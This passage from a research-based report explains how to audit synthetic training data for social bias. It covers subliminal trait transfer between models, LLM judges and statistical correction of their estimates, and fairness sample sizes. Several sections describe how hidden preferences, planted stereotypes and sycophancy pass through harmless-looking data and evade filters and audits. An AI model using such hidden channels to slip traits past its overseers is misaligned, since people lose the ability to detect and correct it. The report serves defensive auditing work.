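The generator's instruction slightly changes which numbers it writes. To imitate those choices, the student has to adjust its weights, the numbers that training changes, and the same adjustment also makes it more likely to mention owls. Cloud and colleagues proved that something like this should happen in any neural network, as long as the student and the generator start from the same weights. If the generator takes one small training step towards a trait, and the student then takes a small step towards imitating the generator on any data at all, then

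(change in student's weights) · (change in generator's weights) ≥ 0

The dot is the inner product, which is positive when two changes point in broadly the same direction. Imitation moves the student towards the trait, except in rare cases where the inner product is exactly zero. The theorem doesn't give the size of this effect, which has to be measured in experiments.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction acts much like a single fixed direction added to the generator's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The student learns a similar direction from the data.

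### Faithful paraphrases

Few teams train a model on lists of random numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, therefore tested ordinary sentences. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify things. GPT-4.1 nano, told that it loved dolphins, then paraphrased each sentence about 15 times. The paraphrases went through several checks:

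1. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored how faithful each paraphrase was from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded everything that scored 0.95 or less. This removed about 15%.
2. A word filter discarded anything that mentioned dolphins or related ideas, including "ocean" and "swim".
3. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rescored a sample and rejected only about 2% of what the first judge had accepted. The researchers read these rejected paraphrases and found no systematic change in meaning.

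The resulting student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from a generator with no favourite animal. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles but less than 3 for elephants and wolves. For owls it was 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers then had the generator paraphrase sentences that attacked its favourite animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and its preference for eagles rose by 12.8 points in the matching experiment. The first judge had rejected almost half of the paraphrases about dolphins and more than 60% of those about eagles.

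A few softened sentences got through, including a paraphrase that changed "brutal predators" to "fierce hunters". Gisler and colleagues found only seven such cases for dolphins, or 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases they checked, which is probably too few to explain the result. But people read only the paraphrases on which the two judges disagreed, and a careful human review of the rest might have found other differences in tone.

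Our team might try to correct a generator that favours warm, devoted nurses by having it rewrite biographies of blunt, ambitious ones. If social stereotypes pass from generator to student the way a liking for dolphins can, the student could still pick up some of the stereotype from the corrected text.

### How far does the effect reach?

Most of the evidence concerns a generator and a student built from the same model. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B. Preferences did transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but those models reportedly started from the same weights.

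In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report weak transfer between different models. They also discuss a related effect called phantom transfer, in which the generator answers everyday instructions instead of writing numbers. In this case, a preference can pass between different models even after a judge told about the preference has removed suspicious answers. But this data keeps faint traces of the preference that people and LLM judges can often identify by reading. Human review may therefore be more likely to catch the problem in cases where changing the generator doesn't help.

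Choosing a generator from a different model family than the model being trained is still a sensible precaution, but some teams, including the one behind A.X K2, use the same family for both. Li and colleagues also used one model as both the generator and the model trained on its output, so some of the harm they measured could have spread subliminally. Their experiments can't separate this from the effect of ordinary stereotypes in the text.

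Most of the traits in these experiments are toy examples, such as a favourite animal, because they are easy to measure. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) addresses social bias more directly, examining whether someone could plant stereotypes about race, gender, religion or class in harmless-looking data.

It is also unclear how much of a generator's attitude passes to the student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a generator that hated cats. Asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat 39% of the time, almost as often as students of a cat-loving generator (42%) and much more often than the original model (8%). Training had mostly passed on the subject of cats rather than the hatred. The attitude mattered more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the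 time if the generator loved it and 3% if the generator hated it. This difference matters for social bias because a model can mention a group more often without being more negative about it.

### Is it an artefact of one training method?

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on a popular way of fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

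W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

W₀ is a block of original weights, and B and A are the small matrices that training changes. The rank r limits how many independent directions the addition can have, and α sets its scale. In the open models that Nief and colleagues tested, preferences passed most strongly at intermediate ranks, weakly at very low or high ones, and not at all with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight.

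The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a generator that favored wolves named wolves 50% of the time with the standard system prompt from its training, but 13% of the time without it. Nief and colleagues could test only open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Their argument therefore doesn't establish what happened in the GPT-4.1 nano experiments.

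Feng and colleagues replied in November that the earlier comparison had used one learning rate, or step size, for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and weakened steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a generator that favored cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

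But full fine-tuning also passed on the preference once the dataset contained 500,000 different lists. Repeating a set of 10,000 lists 40 times was much less effective than adding new ones, possibly because a student can memorise a small dataset but must learn how the generator tends to choose in order to fit a large one.

The effect is therefore not limited to LoRA. The point about fragility still applies, because Feng and colleagues tested their student models with the same default system prompt they used in training. A product that runs with a different prompt might show the trait much less.

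These results suggest that trying a dataset on a student model before using it can miss problems. If a team fully fine-tunes a trial student on 10,000 examples and finds nothing wrong, the real run on 500,000 examples from the same generator could still pass on a trait. A trial is more informative if it uses the same training method as the real run and as much of the data as is practical.

### When the judge has the preference

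An LLM judge can pass a preference to a student model without writing any of its training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small student models wrote invented words or numbers. A judge with a hidden favourite animal scored each attempt, and training rewarded the students for higher-scoring ones without showing them any text from the judge.

To isolate the effect of the judge's preference, the researchers compared pairs of runs that differed only in which animal the judge favoured. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, and excluded two because the students' text was unsuitable. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student reliably shifted towards its judge's animal. The shift disappeared when the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' scores.

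The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the answers students gave often hardly changed. The researchers detected no transfer when the judges came from a different model family. They also tested judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and these tendencies carried over to some students' answers.

Reading the text is of little use in this setting, because the student wrote it and the preference is in the pattern of scores. Our team uses its judge to filter biographies, not to reward a student, so the result doesn't apply directly. But it gives us another reason to choose a judge from a different model family than the student.

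### Looking inside the models

If a trait isn't visible in the text, researchers can look for it inside the models. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tried this before training a student. They ran the generated numbers through the original model and recorded its activations and gradients, which show how training on the data would change the model. The gradients correlated with the generator's bias, but the activations did not.

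The reported correlation is for generators that the experimenters had biased by adding a direction to the activations, not by giving instructions in a prompt. They also knew that direction in advance, so they could compare the gradients with it. A team with an unknown bias would have no known direction to use for this comparison.

Reviewers have more to examine in the trained student. Hadley and Gultepe measured how training changed the student's activations and looked up which words that change favoured. For students of directly altered generators, the list was full of words like "Cats" and "Owl". For students of prompted generators, the list was mostly noise, although in some cases these students had learned the preference at least as well.

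Amjith and colleagues had more success examining the weights. Their "weight lens" shows which words the change in a student's weights makes more likely. It identified the trait of nearly every student they trained, across 35 animals, colours, patterns, art styles and objects. It needs only the student and the original model, not the training data.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, designed a method for traits that nobody has thought to look for. One generator writes several datasets for different tasks, and the researchers train a separate student on each. The skills that students learn should vary with the task, while a trait that affects everything the generator writes should change every student in much the same way. For any direction v in which the weights can move, they define

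inconsistency(v) = variance of the movement along v / (average movement along v)²

Suppose four students move by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in the direction of a trait, and by 8, 2, 5 and 1 in the direction of a coding skill. The skill accounts for much more of the change, but its inconsistency (variance divided by the squared average) is 0.47, compared with 0.005 for the trait. In the simplest case, the method divides each average by its variance, which gives 200 for the trait and about 0.5 for the skill. The researchers then exaggerate the direction that stands out and see what the model talks about. In their tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the model brought up the animal in reply to unrelated prompts.

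The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It can also miss a trait that appears much more strongly in some datasets than in others. Egan and colleagues consider such traits less dangerous, but a stereotype about nurses might well be one of them, appearing more strongly in biographies than in maths problems.

None of these methods is safe to rely on alone. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that the right audit depends on where in the network the trait travels:

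- **A small image classifier.** A calculation made before training predicted almost perfectly how much would transfer, with a correlation of about 0.95. The same calculation was not a usable test for language models.
- **A preference for a named company.** Madl removed the company's name from what the student learned to copy, but the student's probability of producing it still rose to 0.40 on average. Related entries in the model's vocabulary had carried the preference. A scan of the trained student for words that have become unusually likely can catch this.
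- **Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong.** The student picked up about 63% of the generator's tendency, and four different audits missed it. A team that ran only the word scan would have concluded that this student was clean.

Testing the student's behaviour remains the most direct check, but the result depends on the questions. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the generator's favourite in stories and everyday answers. Our team should therefore ask its student direct questions about nurses and engineers and also have it write freely about them.

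### Peer reviews that grow more alike

A filter can also let through data that narrows a student's range of opinions. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on official reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review the 2024 papers. They then trained new students on mixtures of official and generated reviews of those papers.

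Every mixture went through the same filter, which removed malformed reviews, follow-up comments and examples that were too long for the model. The filter checked only the form of the reviews, so it could not detect that the opinions in them were becoming more uniform.

Ho and colleagues found the narrowing when they had each student review 2,000 papers held out of training. On the conference's scale, a 6 is a weak recommendation to accept and a 3 is a rejection. The last column gives the average distance between the embeddings of separate reviews of the same paper, so a lower number means the reviews are more alike.

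| Generated share of training reviews | Ratings of 6 | Ratings of 3 | Entropy of ratings | Distance between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.4% | 20.1% | 2.31 | 0.159 |
| 33% | 43.3% | 8.9% | 2.14 | 0.153 |
| 100% | 40.0% | 11.2% | 2.18 | 0.142 |

Entropy measures how evenly a student uses the rating scale. If pᵢ is the share of papers that receive rating i,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A student that used n ratings equally often would have an entropy of log₂ n, so the fall from 2.31 to 2.18 is like going from 5.0 equally common ratings to 4.5. Most of the change in ratings had already happened when a third of the reviews were generated. The students increasingly gave weaker papers a 5 or a 6, so they were losing the harsher opinions in particular.

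A test of accuracy would have given little warning, because the share of recommendations that matched the official ones fell only from 74.6% to 72.5%. Reading the reviews might have helped more, since one student model trained entirely on generated reviews kept repeating that a paper's results were "not convincing enough". The shift in ratings would have been harder to spot this way, because a rating of 6 doesn't look wrong in any single review.

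Ho and colleagues also trained a further generation. Students whose predecessor had trained on generated reviews lost more variety when they received generated reviews again. Those that received only official reviews were about as varied as students without that history, so the damage seems at least partly reversible.

The experiment used one fairly small model and did not compare social groups. Some of the official reviews may also have been written with AI help, which would make the true difference between human and generated reviews harder to see. Our team could still easily reuse the measurements. Before training anything, we could sort the nurses' reasons for choosing their job into categories and compare the entropy in the generated and real biographies, separately for men and women.

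### Prejudice against a dialect

Human judgements can remove open prejudice but leave hidden prejudice. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested language models rather than synthetic training data. They showed the models text in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the writer. The text never stated the writer's race.

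The models associated the dialect with negative traits and less prestigious jobs, even when they described Black people favourably if asked about them directly. The safeguard was training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. It reduced the open stereotypes but not the prejudice against the dialect. A team that tested the model only with questions about "Black people" would have concluded that the feedback had worked.

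Those models are now several generations old, so the result doesn't measure bias in today's generators. Abdullah X tested Chilean surnames and found that hidden associations don't always affect decisions, but that test can't show whether the prejudice against dialect has gone.

Our team can test its own generator in the same way. If the generator labels job applications as "hire" or "reject", the team can write each cover letter in two dialects with the same content and compare the labels. Swapping names and pronouns would not reveal this prejudice, because it leaves the dialect unchanged. Native speakers should check the letters, since a clumsy imitation of the dialect could itself affect the labels.

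### From experiments to products

In the experiments on subliminal learning and peer reviews, the researchers chose the trait or the share of generated data themselves, so they knew what to measure. A company that noticed an odd preference in its product would have to work back from the preference to its cause. Hadley and Gultepe point out that even a team that traced the behaviour to the right data might not see any connection between the two.

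Bias in the pymetrics hiring tool got past checks, but that case did not involve generated data. When generated data is involved, outsiders often can't begin an investigation because companies disclose so little about their datasets. A lack of confirmed incidents would therefore be weak evidence that such problems are rare.

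## Does combining metrics and human review work better?

Combining metrics with human review can give a better estimate of how common a problem is than either check alone, but there is little evidence yet on whether it leads to fairer models. Developers can use metrics to decide what people read, use people's verdicts to correct an LLM judge, or have people define a harm and use software to count how often it occurs. All three approaches can miss a fault that neither reviewers nor software recognise, so it also helps to test the generator and the student model directly.

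### Using metrics to decide what people read

A random sample contains few members of small groups. Only 750 of our team's 50,000 biographies are about male nurses, for example, so the team might read 200 of those and 200 of the rest.

Suppose it finds stereotypes in 40 of the male nurses' biographies and in two of the others. That is 42 out of 400, or 10.5%, but male nurses make up half of what the team read and only 1.5% of the dataset. To estimate the rate for the whole dataset, the team has to weight each group by its real size:

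overall rate = 1.5% × 20% + 98.5% × 1% ≈ 1.3%

People can also concentrate on examples where automatic checks disagree. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) suggests this as a direction for research, because people and metrics may be good at finding different kinds of error.

Reviewers may never read the biographies that pass every check. Suppose 1,000 biographies contain a stereotype, and a word list and an LLM judge each flag half of them, independently of each other. Reviewers who read every biography that only one check flagged could find 500 of the 1,000. Both checks would miss another 250, or more if they tend to miss the same stereotypes. The team should therefore spend some of its reading time on a random sample of biographies that passed both.

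A model's uncertainty can also guide human review. Beck describes a study of satellite images in which the model's reported uncertainty helped reduce the work left for experts. This would probably work less well for stereotypes, because a model may be quite confident about a stereotype it has learned.

Disagreement between people can show which examples need an expert. In *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, Beck, Steinberg and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 extract emissions figures from 139 company reports, and two trained non-experts checked each report separately. Their answers became final for the 83 reports where they agreed on everything and neither asked for help. Two pairs of experts reviewed the other 56 and agreed on half of them, and all four experts discussed the rest. For 97% of values, the experts chose an answer that one of the non-experts had given.

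The procedure saved a lot of expert time, but nobody checked how often two non-experts had agreed on a wrong answer. Both had seen GPT-4's figure first, which may have led them to the same mistake. Half of the 139 reports contained no figures that met the researchers' rules, so some of the agreement may also have been easy to reach. Two non-experts could also overlook the same stereotype in a biography, and the biography would then never reach an expert.

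### Correcting a judge's estimate

An LLM judge can read the whole dataset, but its count will be wrong if it misses more stereotypes than it wrongly flags, or the reverse. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to correct such a count with a small random sample that people have also labelled:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the whole dataset + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

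Suppose the judge flags 4% of our team's 50,000 biographies. People then read a random 400 and flag 28 of them (7%), while the judge flags 18 of the same 400 (4.5%). The judge's rate is 2.5 points too low on the sample, so the team adds 2.5 points to its rate on the whole dataset:

4% + (7% − 4.5%) = 6.5%

The uncertainty depends mainly on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual biographies. With n biographies in the sample and N in the dataset, the 95% margin of error is

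margin ≈ 1.96 × √[ variance of (judge − people) / n + variance of judge / N ]

For each biography, "judge − people" is 1 if only the judge flags it, −1 if only people do, and 0 if they agree. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this difference in terms of the judge's mistakes:

variance of (judge − people) = share wrongly flagged + share missed − (judge's average error)²

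Suppose the judge and the people both flag 15 biographies, the judge alone flags 3 and people alone flag 13. The variance is 3/400 + 13/400 − 0.025², or about 0.039, which makes the margin about 2 points. A worse judge might also flag 18 biographies but agree with people on only 6 of them:

| Method | Estimated rate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 50,000 biographies | 4.0% | 0.2 |
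| People alone, 400 biographies | 7.0% | 2.5 |
| People and the better judge | 6.5% | 2.0 |
| People and the worse judge | 6.5% | 2.9 |
| People and the worse judge, with less weight on the judge | 6.9% | 2.4 |

Using the judge alone gives by far the smallest margin of error, but probably the least accurate estimate. The margin accounts only for chance, and having the judge read more biographies doesn't correct for stereotypes it consistently misses.

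Adding the better judge helps as much as having people read about 250 more biographies. The extra reviews would cost about $90 at the crowdworker rates estimated earlier, so a cheap judge saves money here but the most expensive one doesn't.

The worse judge makes the estimate less precise than people's labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

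corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the whole dataset − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The data determines the best value, which is about 0.27 for the worse judge. With a good enough judge, the gain can be large. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also reports that a corrected estimate can be more precise than one based on human labels alone.

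Teams often skip the correction when their judge agrees well with people. The better judge in this example agrees with people on 96% of the biographies, with a kappa of 0.63, which researchers commonly call "substantial" agreement. It still misses nearly half of the stereotypes that people flag.

Arawjo (2026) ran simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and found that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores too often reported differences that didn't exist. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo also shows the problem with a real judge in "substantial agreement" with people. In that example, imagined researchers combined several judges, validated them on separate data and had two people score a random subset, but would still have published a false finding.

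As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlations for the two judges in the table are 0.42 and 0.05. Arawjo's software won't report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels, though checking for a rare fault takes far more.

### What the correction can't fix

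The formula treats reviewers' verdicts as the truth, so it can't correct mistakes that all the reviewers make. If they recognise only 60% of stereotypes and raise no false alarms, a corrected rate of 6.5% means a true rate of nearly 11%. That is well outside the margin of error, and adding more reviewers who miss the same stereotypes wouldn't help. A team can measure how many stereotypes reviewers miss by planting stereotyped biographies in the sample, as long as it leaves them out when calculating the corrected rate.

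People also have to label the sample before they see the judge's labels. Otherwise anchoring will make the two sets of labels more alike, and the correction will be too small. The sample must be drawn at random from the dataset being checked. If the team changes its prompt and generates a new batch, it needs a new sample.

The team also can't tell from this result which biographies are faulty. A rate of 6.5% means that about 3,250 of the 50,000 biographies are stereotyped. The judge flags 2,000, and if about five in six of those flags are right, as in the sample, discarding every flagged biography would still leave nearly half of the stereotyped ones in the dataset.

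To compare two groups, the team needs to correct the judge's results separately for each. Suppose 7% of both women's and men's biographies contain a stereotype, but the judge catches 60% of those about women and only 30% of those about men. It flags 4.2% of the women's biographies and 2.1% of the men's. If the team measures the judge's detection rate on women's biographies and applies it to both groups, it will estimate 7% for women and 3.5% for men, and wrongly conclude that the rates differ.

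Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem when comparing two language models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as

J = share of correct answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected − 1

where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's correction for both could reverse the result, so that the less accurate model appeared clearly better. In simulations with a weak judge, a shared correction could be worse than no correction at all.

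### How reliable are LLM judges?

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four models as judges of student essays, harmful answers and records of AI agents at work, and found that none was reliable on every test. They changed the texts in ways that should alter the verdict, such as making an acceptable answer break a rule, and in ways that shouldn't, such as paraphrasing them or changing only their spacing.

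The judges gave the expected verdict about 60% to 79% of the time on average on two sets of answers that needed a yes or no. On essays scored from 1 to 6, they gave the expected score only 37% to 53% of the time. Changes in spacing often caused more errors than paraphrasing did, although paraphrasing caused more on one set of answers. A team that wants a judge to rate stereotyping from 1 to 6 might do better with a yes-or-no question.

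The judges also made different kinds of mistakes. In 16 agent records with planted violations, Claude Opus 4.5 missed five and the others missed two each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four of 16 acceptable records, and the others one each. The best three-judge panel was no more accurate than the best single judge. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four, was also among the most accurate.

These results are rough, because each benchmark supplied only 10 to 16 original texts and none of the tests was about social bias. All four models are also out of date. But our team can easily run the same tests on its own judge. We could add a stereotype to a harmless biography and see whether the verdict changes, then alter only the layout and see whether the verdict stays the same.

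Using the same model as generator and judge is riskier. Arawjo lists known biases of LLM judges, including preferences for their own output and for long or confident answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a similar bias, overconfidence in answers from the judge's own model family. Its method adjusts the judge's confidence for different groups of answers, and also made the judge better at predicting which answers people prefer. Our team could try treating men's and women's biographies as such groups, although the tests covered general preferences, not stereotypes.

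When the judge comes from the generator's family, a shared blind spot is much more dangerous if the judge decides which biographies people read than if people correct its count. If the judge chooses the biographies, the stereotypes it misses may never reach a person. If people correct its count, those stereotypes still appear in the random sample, so the estimate becomes less precise but remains correct on average.

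### Having people define the harm

Software can only count what someone has defined, so a team can also start by reading the data. Suppose reviewers read 200 biographies and notice that they tend to credit women's success to kindness and men's to skill. The team could define "success credited to kindness", add examples that do and don't fit, and have an automated judge apply the definition to all 50,000 biographies. If the judge finds it in 9% of women's biographies and 3% of men's, the team can correct those figures by reviewing a random sample for each sex, then check each new prompt against them.

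Once someone had noticed that a generator kept mentioning tacos, a simple word count could show whether a new prompt had solved the problem.

Researchers can also train an automatic filter on people's ratings. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes studies in which crowdworkers rated whether generated questions and answers were correct, or whether sentences were grammatical, and researchers trained a model to predict those ratings. Filtering for bias this way is riskier because the filter will learn the raters' prejudices. If they tend to rate African American English as toxic, the filter will discard harmless text in that dialect throughout the dataset.

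The team also needs new human labels to test the filter, because testing it on the examples used to build it can make it look better than it is. According to Arawjo, tools for building LLM judges rarely keep the examples used for building and testing separate.

### What tests of combined checks have found

Few experiments seem to compare metrics alone, human review alone and both together on the same generated data. A medical study comes closest, although it used real data. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, measured fairness gaps in models that analyse health records and medical images. Labelling is slow in this field, where an expert can take 2 to 15 minutes to label a single image.

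The researchers had correct answers for a small random sample of patients and model predictions for many more. Within each group, they used the sample to learn how the predictions and other patient information related to the correct answers. They then estimated the missing answers and used the larger set of patients to calculate the gap between groups.

This cut the variance of the estimated gap by about half compared with using the labelled patients alone. Labelling twice as many patients would have had about the same effect, which is to shrink the margin of error by about 30%. With the same reduction, the margin on the 5-point gap in true positive rates in our earlier job applicant example would fall from 8 points to just under 6, so the team still couldn't distinguish the gap from zero. The study measured how precisely a team can estimate a known type of gap, but didn't test whether the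 team would notice a new type of bias.

*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (Karri and Mallireddy, 2025) tested a pipeline that combined automated checks with human review of generated text. GPT-4 rewrote sentences so that they described someone of the other sex. Software discarded rewrites that were malformed, duplicated or toxic, that failed to change the person's sex, or that no longer fitted their label. The plan was for people to then read a random 5% of the rest. If they found too many faults, the team would change the prompt or the filters and regenerate the affected part.

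The student's task was simply to detect whether a sentence mentioned cash:

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Gap between men and women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 96.7% | 7.2 |
| With simple word swaps added | 95.6% | 0.7 |
| With checked GPT-4 rewrites added | 99.1% | 1.9 |

The checked GPT-4 rewrites gave the best accuracy, but simple word swaps left a smaller gap without any checking. Karri and Mallireddy report that people who evaluated the rewrites found them fluent and true to their labels, but give no figures. They also didn't test a version without human review, so we can't tell whether reading that 5% made any difference. The GPT-4 rewrites avoid some strange sentences. When bridesmaids zip up a bride's wedding dress in the original, a word swap has groomsmen zip up a groom's wedding dress, while GPT-4 has them fasten his tie.

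### Testing the generator and recording where data came from

Some faults don't show in the data, so no combination of checks on the data will reveal them. In the experiments on subliminal learning, nobody could find the generator's love of owls in the lists of numbers it produced. But the generator had been instructed to love owls, so it would presumably have named the owl if asked for its favourite animal.

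Our team can test its generator in the same way, by asking it to recommend salaries or choose between job applicants who differ only in name, sex or dialect, and comparing the answers. The team has to use the same model version, instructions and example biographies as in the real pipeline, since any of these can change the result. It should also repeat the test when the provider updates the model.

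Testing the generator takes little effort, and the team can do it before generating anything. But it finds only the biases that someone thinks to test for, and a bias in the generator's answers may not affect the biographies it writes. Even an unbiased generator can produce a skewed dataset if the seeds or filters are skewed. The test therefore works best as an early warning, and the team still needs the other checks even if the result is good.

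Recording where each example came from makes problems easier to trace. Zhang and colleagues list provenance, the origin of data, among the things that make generated data trustworthy. Karri and Mallireddy's procedure stores the prompt template, generation settings, automatic scores and any human verdict with each generated sentence. Our team should also record the model version, the seed and everything the filters discarded.

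If the team later finds that the student rejects Arab candidates too often, it can use these records to look for the cause. Suppose the biographies came from five prompts. The team can train five more students, leaving out the biographies from a different prompt each time, and see which student treats Arab candidates more fairly. With a small dataset and student, each run would cost a few dollars, although the team should repeat each one because results vary by chance. This method won't work if all five prompts cause the problem, but then the generator is a more likely source.

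When a dataset comes from elsewhere, the team can record only what its publisher discloses. The team should at least find out which model wrote the text, because hidden traits pass most easily between models that started from the same weights.

### Testing the student on real people

Testing the student model on real people's biographies can detect harm even if nobody could have seen its cause in the data. The team still has to trace the cause, and the records help with that.

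The test also needs more people than teams might expect. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, explain how to choose group sizes that give an audit a high chance of detecting a real gap. For two equal groups with rates near 50%, a standard formula for an 80% chance is

people needed per group ≈ 3.9 / gap²

For a gap of 5 percentage points (0.05), this gives about 1,570 people per group. With the 770 per group in the earlier cost estimate, the margin of error would be 5 points, but a real 5-point gap would be statistically significant only about half the time.

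Unequal group sizes make small gaps harder to detect. If our team can find only 200 real biographies of male nurses, it will probably miss a gap smaller than about 10 points, however many biographies of female nurses it adds. It could look for more biographies of male nurses or combine several test sets. If it can do neither, it should report how large a gap the test could have missed, not just that it found no significant difference.
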